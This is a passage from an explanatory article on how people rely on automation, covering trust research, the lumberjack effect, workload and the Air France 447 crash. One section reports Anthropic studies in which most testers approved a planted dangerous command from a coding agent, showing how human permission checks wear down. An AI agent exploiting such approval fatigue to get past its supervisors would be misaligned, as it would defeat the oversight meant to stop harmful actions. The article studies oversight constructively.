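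The operator will probably not keep catching half the errors, either. As errors become rarer, the operator has fewer chances to learn what they look like, and those that remain may be in cases that people also find hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Showing people its two leading answers made them considerably more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not, although the designers had hoped human judgement would help on these questions.

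Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to tell wrong advice from right from their readiness to reject advice. The measure of ability is called d′ (d-prime), and here

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An operator who catches 50 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of correct advice has a d′ of 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Readiness to reject depends on the criterion, which is how suspicious the advice must look before the operator rejects it. Raising the criterion reduces needless rejections, but it also lets more errors through.

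For any d′, the theory gives the criterion that maximises accuracy. With the 90 per cent reliable aid, this operator should adopt a stricter criterion, which would catch only about 30 per cent of errors and reject about 1.5 per cent of correct advice, for an accuracy of 91.6 per cent. With the 99 per cent reliable aid, the best criterion would catch only about 2 per cent of errors and reject almost no correct advice. Accuracy would then be 99.01 per cent, a hundredth of a percentage point higher than with blind acceptance. Being more suspicious would make things worse unless errors are very harmful. To improve accuracy, the operator needs better evidence about which advice is wrong.

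*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as signal detection. Overseers can do well only if they have timely signs of trouble and notice them. How they interpret those signs depends partly on their prior beliefs and on how serious they think the downsides of errors and interventions are.

### How researchers measure reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments on AI advice that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and only 22 of 729 search results qualified. The basic method is to record separately how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). The under-reliance rate is f, and the over-reliance rate is 1 − c, provided that people who reject wrong advice go on to find the right answer.

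Many other studies record only how often people agree with the aid, which can be misleading because people who agree equally often can differ in accuracy. The operator in the first row of the table agrees with the aid in 90.5 per cent of cases and is correct in 90.5 per cent. The person who matches probabilities at random agrees in 90 per cent but is correct in only 82 per cent.

Agreement also doesn't show that the advice made any difference, because the person may have reached the same answer independently. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore answered alone first and could then revise their answer after seeing the advice. This reveals the advice's influence, but in most control rooms the advice is on the screen from the start. Twenty of the experiments also used novices, so the measures have had little testing with experts.

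Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. On this view, someone who gets good results by accepting everything from an accurate system is merely complying. But if appropriate reliance means relying on automation when that gives the better result, accepting everything can be appropriate. The operator in the second row of the table can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, yet would be more accurate if they accepted all of it. The two definitions agree only when people can tell right advice from wrong well enough to satisfy the inequality.

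For alarms, Patton distinguishes "compliance", which means acting on an alarm, from "reliance", which here has the narrower meaning of assuming all is well when the alarm is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, so people respond late or not at all, while missed events mainly weaken reliance, so people look at the raw data more often. A single score for alarm use would mix the two effects.

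When automation carries out a task itself, there may be no separate advice to accept or reject, so researchers instead record how long people leave it engaged, how often they take over, or how often they look at what it is doing. Time engaged is easy to log, but it shows only how much people rely on the automation. To judge whether they rely on it too much, a researcher also needs to know how well they would have done without it.

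### What a trust questionnaire measures

Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation. The most widely cited is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, in which people rate 12 statements about trust and distrust from 1 to 7. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of AI, McGrath and colleagues have validated the questionnaire for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

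These results suggest that the questionnaires measure trust. They don't show whether anyone's trust is well calibrated, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular detection rate. Two controllers who both expect a conflict detector to catch 90 per cent of conflicts may circle different numbers. To assess calibration, a researcher has to measure what the automation can do in the same conditions. It also helps to vary the automation's reliability and see whether trust changes with it.

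In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) varied the reliability of an aid that helped participants identify colours. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust did not differ at any point. A researcher who had only the trust questionnaires would have concluded that participants had not noticed the change, although their behaviour was adapting to it.

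### How weakly trust and reliance are related

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence, their general word for reliance, in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low". An earlier version of the review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, and gives the weighted average as 0.15 in its results and 0.13 in its discussion. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent (0.15 squared) of the variation in how much people relied on automation.

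The 0.71 comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments. About half of the participants counted come from five correlations reported by Chien and colleagues, so the average depends heavily on their work. The three correlations from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant study are all slightly negative, but with 18 operators none is distinguishable from zero.

The negative figures are compatible with Lee's experiments, in which trust helped to predict operators' choices, because a correlation across people measures only whether those who trust more also rely more. Suppose one operator rates a detector 80 out of 100 and follows half of its alerts, while another rates it 50 and follows 70 per cent. If the detector improves, both may trust it more and follow it more, while the more trusting operator still relies on it less. Trust can therefore influence each person's reliance over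 time even when the correlation across people is low. But when the correlation is low, a manager can't use a trust survey to find out which operators rely on a system too much.

In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast on average. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, trust did not rise more than dependence. Still, a designer who improves a system and then surveys its users' trust may overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

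Trust may have more to do with how closely people watch automation. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because the average combines three correlations from two studies, with 35 and 6 participants, and Balfe and colleagues found no such relationship among railway signallers.

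### Workload, self-confidence, risk and effort

If trust accounts for so little of reliance, other things must influence it. Hoff and Bashir, whose review Patton draws on, suggested that trust and reliance are less closely related when people can't judge how much the automation is helping or have little choice about using it.

Heavy workload reduces that freedom, because someone with too much to do may have to hand over part of it. Patton cites four studies in which people relied on automation more as their tasks became harder, but also two with evidence of the opposite. Difficulty can increase reliance while lowering trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder task can make people feel they need the aid more, but can also cause the aid to make more visible errors, which lowers their trust. Patton also describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people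 with a higher workload trusted an automated system less, yet spent less time watching the task it was helping with.

People also use poor automation to save effort for other work. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time may leave people worse off than no aid, but people often rely on flawed automation anyway. This could be sensible if the effort they save helps them do better on other tasks, a benefit that an experiment with only one task cannot show.

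Self-confidence matters too, because people who overrate their own ability may reject an aid even when they have judged the aid correctly. Such misjudgments seem common. Patton cites 1995 work by Riley that found no correlation between people's accuracy when working manually and how much they used automation. Patton also cites studies in which people were overconfident, especially on difficult tasks.

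Patton's own three experiments tested task difficulty and self-confidence together, using automation that people could choose to switch on. In a simulated warehouse, participants used it more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence by a wider margin. Making the task harder didn't affect use, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and use differed only between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation. An operator may therefore leave automation off during a task that is objectively too hard because the task doesn't feel hard.

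Risk can change trust and reliance together. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a study of 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that let them watch videos but left them responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves towards the lane marking, and participants believed half their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a 1-to-7 scale. Manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time people spent looking at the videos fell from 42 to 27 per cent.

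Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers responded appropriately to risk. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of performance, because the swerves also gave drivers a reason to think the automation was working less well. The experiment also does not contradict the low correlation across people, since it compares the same drivers in two situations. Trust and reliance probably moved together because the drivers could take over whenever they liked and had nothing more important to do than watch videos.

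The effort of checking is k in the cost inequality. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort, but opening another screen and making sense of it takes time. In an experiment where people had to ask for extra information before deciding whether to accept an aid's suggestion, Patton found that people who trusted the aid more checked more, with a correlation of 0.35. In studies that tracked eye movements, they checked less. Patton suggests that asking for information is a different kind of behaviour because it takes more effort, though a single experiment with 45 people can't settle that.

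Trust still matters when circumstances force people to rely on automation. Patton points out that someone who distrusts a system but has to use it may feel more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for other work. Two operators who rely equally on the same automation can therefore have very different experiences of the job.

### Seventeen Army aviators

One might expect professional pilots to match their reliance to their trust more closely than students in a laboratory do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four computer tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available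 for every task, and was 70 per cent reliable in two of the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and Jian and colleagues' questionnaire after each one. The computer recorded when they switched automation on. Ranes and colleagues call this delegation if it was unprompted and compliance if it followed a prompt. They measured reliance by how long the automation stayed on.

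Neither questionnaire predicted any of the three behaviours. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Greater use of automation was associated with better scores, by about one point for every 10 per cent increase in use, but it did not reduce perceived workload. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have kept monitoring the automation while it was working.

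Reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. Using both versions equally may have been reasonable rather than a sign of poor calibration, because an aviator with four jobs to do may get better results by handing one over to automation that is right only 70 per cent of the time. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short to tell them apart.

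The results are in line with Patton and Wickens's review, but a study this small is weak evidence that trust had no effect. In a sample of 17, a simple correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and the average correlation in the review was 0.15. Even if trust mattered as much for these aviators as it does in other experiments, the study would probably have missed the effect.

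### How people supervise coding agents

Experiments last minutes or hours, so they show little about how reliance changes over months of use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers a longer period. It analyses how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to have every action approved automatically.

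People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

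That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users rely on the agent appropriately. They measure how often users intervened, but not how many of the agent's errors users caught or how much good work they stopped. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

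The same pattern could have several other causes. Because manual approval was the default, some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it, so the experienced users who remained may be those who trusted it from the start.

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, its own staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures connect supervision to results, but the agent may have improved over that period, so its success doesn't show that staff chose the right moments to step in.

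Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured c directly. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

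Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also knew they were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The decline within sessions fits what the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls confirmation fatigue. Without the rate at which testers rejected safe commands, though, it is impossible to tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve.

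In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Anthropic thinks many are approving requests by reflex, but a high approval rate would also be appropriate if nearly all the commands were safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users catch 13.6 per cent of these. They would then reject about 220 of every 7,350 requests to catch one dangerous command. If all the other rejections were mistakes, then by the cost inequality manual approval would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did more than about 220 times as much harm as a needless rejection, even without counting the time spent reading requests. Deleting a company's database could easily do that much harm, but losing an afternoon's scratch files probably would not.

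## What more automation does to performance in normal operation and in failure

The calculations so far cover how closely a person should supervise a given automated system, but designers also decide how much of the task to automate. Many researchers expect that as the degree of automation rises, people and machine together perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

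The second half compares people who all face a failure, some with more automation and some with less. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings inside the body. Surgeons with a more automated version would be expected to work faster, more accurately and with less effort, but if it failed, to do worse than surgeons whose less automated version had failed. The usual explanation is that people who choose fewer actions themselves have less situation awareness when they have to take over.

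### When the trade-off is worth making

Suppose a designer is choosing between a higher and a lower degree of automation. Let g be the average gain from the higher degree in a case where the automation works, L the average extra loss in a case where it fails, and p the probability that it fails in any one case. The higher degree is better on average if

(1 − p)g > pL

which is the same as

p < g/(g + L)

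The right side is the break-even failure probability. Suppose a tool that turns aircraft by itself saves £20 per conflict when it works, compared with a tool that only highlights conflicts. When it fails, controllers recover more slowly, which costs an extra £1,980 on average. The break-even probability is then 20/(20 + 1,980), or 1 per cent. The more automated tool is worth having if it fails in one conflict in 200, but not if it fails in one in 50.

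| Extra loss in a failure, as a multiple of the routine gain | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that both versions fail equally often. It also treats L as fixed, although L may well grow as failures become rarer, because operators get less practice and expect less trouble. If failures become ten times rarer but each one does ten times as much extra harm, the expected loss from failures stays the same.

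As a designer automates more, the gains in normal operation and the losses when automation fails need not grow at the same rate. If people recovered from failures equally well up to some high degree of automation and then suddenly did much worse, the best choice would be to stop just before the drop. Researchers have therefore looked for such a drop as well as for the trade-off itself.

### Eighteen experiments

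The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks.

Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by people's performance, counting differences in performance that were not statistically significant as ties. For example, if people performed significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, and their performance with those two did not differ significantly, the highest would get a performance rank of 3 and the other two would each get 1.5.

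Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings, and −1 if every pair comes in the opposite order. In the example, two of the three pairs agree and the third is tied, so tau is 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results, weighting every experiment equally.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | t | Critical value they used | Usual one-tailed critical value |
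|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 4.027 | 1.341 | 1.753 |
| Return to manual | 9 | −0.337 | −2.176 | −1.397 | −1.860 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.242 | −1.284 | −1.363 | −1.796 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | −1.809 | −1.372 | −1.812 |

As predicted, more automation went, on average, with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when people had to do the task by hand after a breakdown.

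Onnasch and colleagues tested whether each average could be due to chance by dividing it by its standard error, which gives t, and checking whether t lay beyond a critical value. Their tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. This made them easier to pass than two-tailed tests, which look for an effect in either direction. Their critical values were also lenient, corresponding to a 10 per cent risk of a false positive rather than the usual 5 per cent used in the last column of the table.

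The benefit for routine performance passes all of these tests easily. The decline in return-to-manual performance passes both one-tailed tests, but would miss the usual two-tailed value of 2.306. Situation awareness passes only the lenient one-tailed test, missing the stricter value by 0.003. Workload fails both. The meta-analysis gives a p-value of 0.056 for workload, but a t of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11. Workload fell with more automation in six of those experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

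There are other reasons to treat the two weaker results with care. Onnasch and colleagues counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of poor situation awareness, so that measure partly overlaps with performance. The ranks also don't show how large any effect is. A designer can't tell from an average tau of −0.337 how many seconds or errors a failure will add, and L in the break-even formula depends on those amounts.

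Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which more automation does greater harm to performance after a failure. In six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual, so both the benefit and the harm were larger than in the full set. They suggested that this step is a critical boundary, because choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation even if a machine has done the analysis. They found no level of automation that improved routine performance without worsening return to manual, although some earlier researchers had recommended medium levels in general. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

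The evidence for the boundary is weaker than a figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both of those experiments. Onnasch and colleagues also found the pattern by searching the data after the main analysis, which makes a chance finding more likely.

### Conflicts that the automation missed

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) later compared tools on either side of the proposed boundary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Their 204 participants, far more than in most studies of this kind, were students who controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to accept aircraft entering their sector, hand off those leaving it, and prevent conflicts.

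Half the students used a tool that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass at a safe distance, so the students had to judge which ones needed action. The other half used a tool that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and did nothing about the same six, which the students had to notice and resolve unaided.

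Students with the more automated tool took 12.1 seconds (0.46 standard deviations) longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the simulation's 5-mile minimum separation. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14).

The result covers only half of the lumberjack effect, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students dealt with routine conflicts. The automation failed in a fifth of conflicts, so by the break-even formula, the more automated tool would save time overall if it saved more than about 3 seconds on each of the others. It may well have done so, since it left the students nothing to do in those cases. But a controller would not value all seconds equally, because a delay matters most when two aircraft are about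 to come too close.

The simulation paused every three minutes for the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's ratings shortly before a failure with that student's own average. When trust was one point above the student's average, the odds of resolving the missed conflict were 1.36 times as high. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 58 per cent. Students who were generally more trusting than others did no better or worse, which fits with other evidence that trust predicts reliance poorly across people.

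In an earlier experiment with the more automated tool, Griffiths and colleagues found that students responded more slowly after their own trust had risen, especially if they were already more trusting than most. This is what one would expect if trust simply made people stop checking. The new experiment repeated that condition with the same number of students and did not reproduce the result. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, higher trust predicted better recovery only with the less automated tool. They suggest that students whose trust in that tool rose may have learned which pairs it would highlight, and so knew better when to look for others.

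That explanation is reasonable but uncertain. A direct comparison gave no evidence that the effect of trust differed between the tools, so the lack of an effect in one group may be due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues also analysed each rating in a separate model. Students recovered less well when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and a rise in trust may partly reflect an easier spell of work.

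### Signallers and a closed platform

Students learn a task like this in an afternoon, but the people who supervise real automation have years of experience. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson reported a simulator experiment with six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers controlled trains in an area they knew, with equipment they used every day.

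Each signaller worked for 30 minutes at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest, they set every route by hand. At the middle level, the system sent trains along fixed paths, and the signaller stepped in whenever a train needed to go another way. At the highest, Automatic Route Setting chose and set the routes, as in the later study. Halfway through each session, the researchers announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

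The simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. Scores averaged 75.2 per cent for manual work, 81.8 per cent for fixed paths and 84.8 per cent for Automatic Route Setting. Both kinds of automation scored significantly higher than manual work, but the difference between them was not significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with fixed paths, the simpler kind. Reported workload was lowest with Automatic Route Setting throughout, but it rose most steeply there when the platform closed.

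This supports the first half of the lumberjack effect with professionals and a system in everyday use. It is much less informative about the second half, because the automation kept setting routes elsewhere when the platform closed and so had not broken down. The simulator also produced only one score per session, so Balfe and colleagues could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it.

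The signallers' response to the closure may still help to explain why experts differ from students. Automatic Route Setting could not be relied on to make the right decisions during the disruption, so the signallers placed electronic reminders on the affected track in advance, which prevent the system from sending trains there. They spent several times longer placing reminders with Automatic Route Setting than at the other two levels of automation. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment had no comparable way to limit the automation in advance and could not know when it was about to fail.

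### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work at all. As part of their case, they point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who were not students. The taus for routine performance in those four were −0.816, 0, 0 and 1, which average out near zero. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found any effect on it.

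This argument about failure is weaker than it looks, because only one of the four experiments measured return to manual. That experiment found no effect, but it found none on routine performance either. The experiments therefore show how little researchers knew about professionals, and do not establish that professionals escape the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably conclude that the meta-analysis may be a fair guide to simple tasks that people learn in a few hours, but that it should have included a warning to designers against applying it to complex work.

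The rest of their case comes from their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear power station. A computerised system took them through their operating procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to realise that they could stop the flow by closing another valve in the same line.

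Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what was predicted. Workload and the crews' handling of the fault did not change significantly. However, the crews' own opinions fit the lumberjack effect. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on four of their studies, Jamieson and Skraaning report that with more automation, operators rated their cooperation with it as poorer and felt less involved in the work.

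The slides also describe an earlier experiment on automated procedures that measured performance both in normal operation and when something went wrong. With more automation, people worked more efficiently in normal operation, and they coped with problems equally well at every degree of automation. But most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

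### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2019 experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and maintained their conclusion.

The most basic objection is that the fault was in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the system that guided the crew through the procedure kept working as designed. Wickens and colleagues argue that a test of the lumberjack effect requires the support itself to disappear or go wrong, for example by suggesting a wrong step. More help from a working system should make a plant fault easier to deal with, so finding no harm there would not count against the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the fault a fair test because the automation could not carry on and the crew had to take over.

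Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator might know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and it is the second kind of knowledge that helps in an emergency. This objection is persuasive, but Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly answer that the meta-analysis was hardly stricter, since it counted operators' mistakes as evidence of poor awareness. If neither measure is good, the improvement in the nuclear experiment does not refute the predicted decline, and the decline found in the meta-analysis is also less certain.

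Another complaint is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, the one result that clearly favoured the lumberjack effect. They reply that the hypothesis concerns people's performance rather than their feelings, and that operators may have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar. Both points are fair, but experienced crews may notice a loss of control before it affects their performance, so the ratings are a reason to keep looking for harm to performance, though they do not demonstrate it.

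Wickens and colleagues suspected that the experiment, with only eight crews, was too small to detect a difference in how they handled the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning added two scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no effect of the degree of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, though any such figure depends on the size of the effect sought. More automation now seems unlikely to harm performance greatly in these scenarios, but even a small harm could matter in a nuclear power station.

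Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance in failure, or test the whole hypothesis. Its results on failure are still relevant. Griffiths and colleagues' experiment did not measure routine performance either, and its 12-second delay is still evidence about how people recover.

### What counts as a failure

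The objection about the valve has lasted longer than the other four because it depends on how automation failure is defined, which no further measurement can settle. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when the automated system itself breaks down or gives wrong output, while on a broad one it also fails whenever it does something its operators do not expect, even if the cause is a person's misunderstanding of how it works. The nuclear experiment counts as evidence against the lumberjack effect only if the definition includes a plant fault that stops the automation from continuing.

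In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson reject both extremes and use aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, is the kind of case they mean. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced power as if for landing. The throttle worked as designed, but the crew still faced automation that was doing the wrong thing. Skraaning and Jamieson want a definition that covers such cases without including everything that can go wrong between people and machines, because a hypothesis about "failure" in that broad sense would be almost impossible to test.

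In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke goes further by placing failures within a whole system of several people and machines. This approach suits accidents like Three Mile Island, where no single fault explains the outcome. It also makes experiments harder to design, because a researcher can switch off one tool at a chosen moment far more easily than make a whole organisation fail.

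The choice of how to define failure also affects the break-even calculation. The loss L may be large when a tool silently misses a conflict, but negative when the plant develops a fault that the tool helps to manage. Suppose the routine gain from more automation is 1 unit per case. In 1 per cent of cases the tool fails silently, and the higher degree of automation loses an extra 50 units. In another 4 per cent the plant develops a fault, and the higher degree saves 5 units. The average benefit is 0.95 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.65 units per case. If silent failures become three times as common, at the expense of routine cases, the average becomes a loss of 0.37 units. A designer who used a single failure rate and a single average loss could miss that change. Estimating each kind of failure separately is therefore more useful than deciding which kinds count as failures.

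Other parts of the dispute are about data. An experiment could test whether licensed crews recover more slowly when a highly automated procedure system suggests a wrong step, by measuring routine work and recovery in the same crews. Whether higher trust helps or harms recovery is also an empirical question, and Griffiths and colleagues' two experiments gave conflicting results. The argument over situation awareness is partly about data and partly about definitions, because researchers have to agree on what an operator should know before they can measure whether more automation reduces that knowledge.

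Researchers also disagree about how to determine the degree of automation. In one study from their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined six realistic nuclear scenarios that experts had classified as having high or low automation. They tried to check the classifications against records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. Depending on how they combined these figures, they could justify almost any classification. Onnasch and colleagues avoided this problem by including only experiments whose conditions could be clearly ranked by degree of automation, so their results do not apply to systems that cannot be ranked.

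Some airlines ran into the same problem after defining levels of automation for their pilots as a simple ladder, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, and the resulting combinations do not fit on a ladder. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whichever combination suited the situation.

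## How automation changes workload, from boredom to overload

When pilots choose how much automation to use, they also choose how much work to do themselves. Reducing workload is a common reason to automate, and automation often does reduce it over a whole shift. But it can also make the busiest minutes busier, because most automation takes over routine work and returns it to people when something goes wrong.

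### A lower average and a higher peak

Suppose an operator can cope with 100 units of demand at once. Controlling a plant by hand takes 50 units, and diagnosing a fault takes another 30. If a fault lasts five minutes out of 100, the operator's workload averages 51.5 units and peaks at 80.

Now suppose automation controls the plant, and supervising the automation takes only 20 units. When it fails, the operator has to control the plant by hand (50 units), diagnose the fault (30) and find out what state the plant is in (30), which a manual operator would already know. The average falls to 24.5 units, but the peak rises to 110, more than the operator can cope with. Real demands can't simply be added together like this, but the example shows how automation can make a job easier on most days and harder in an emergency.

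The conditions for overload can develop long before a failure, when the operator has little to do and turns to other work or unrelated thoughts. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew simulated approaches and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. They tended to think about other things instead of using the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

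When an alarm sounds, the operator has to return to the task, work out what has happened and often take manual control, all at once. Controlling the system takes attention away from diagnosis, and without a diagnosis the operator may not know which control actions are safe.

### The first minutes after Air France 447's autopilot disconnected

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had been cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Official investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

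| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes manual control as the aircraft begins to roll |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot announces that they have lost the speeds, then begins reading out fault messages |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
| 45 seconds | The second co-pilot starts calling the captain |
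| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

Flying the aircraft was difficult in itself. It rolled 8.4 degrees in two seconds, and the controls no longer responded as they did in normal flight. The pilot flying raised the nose too far, so the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Within a minute, it was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

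The other pilot was trying to find the fault. The cockpit display showed messages about its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none about the unreliable speed measurements. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The investigators concluded that watching the flight path and identifying the failure interfered with each other, and that trying to understand the situation while flying may have overloaded the pilot at the controls. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have recognised it amid the noise, or may not have believed it.

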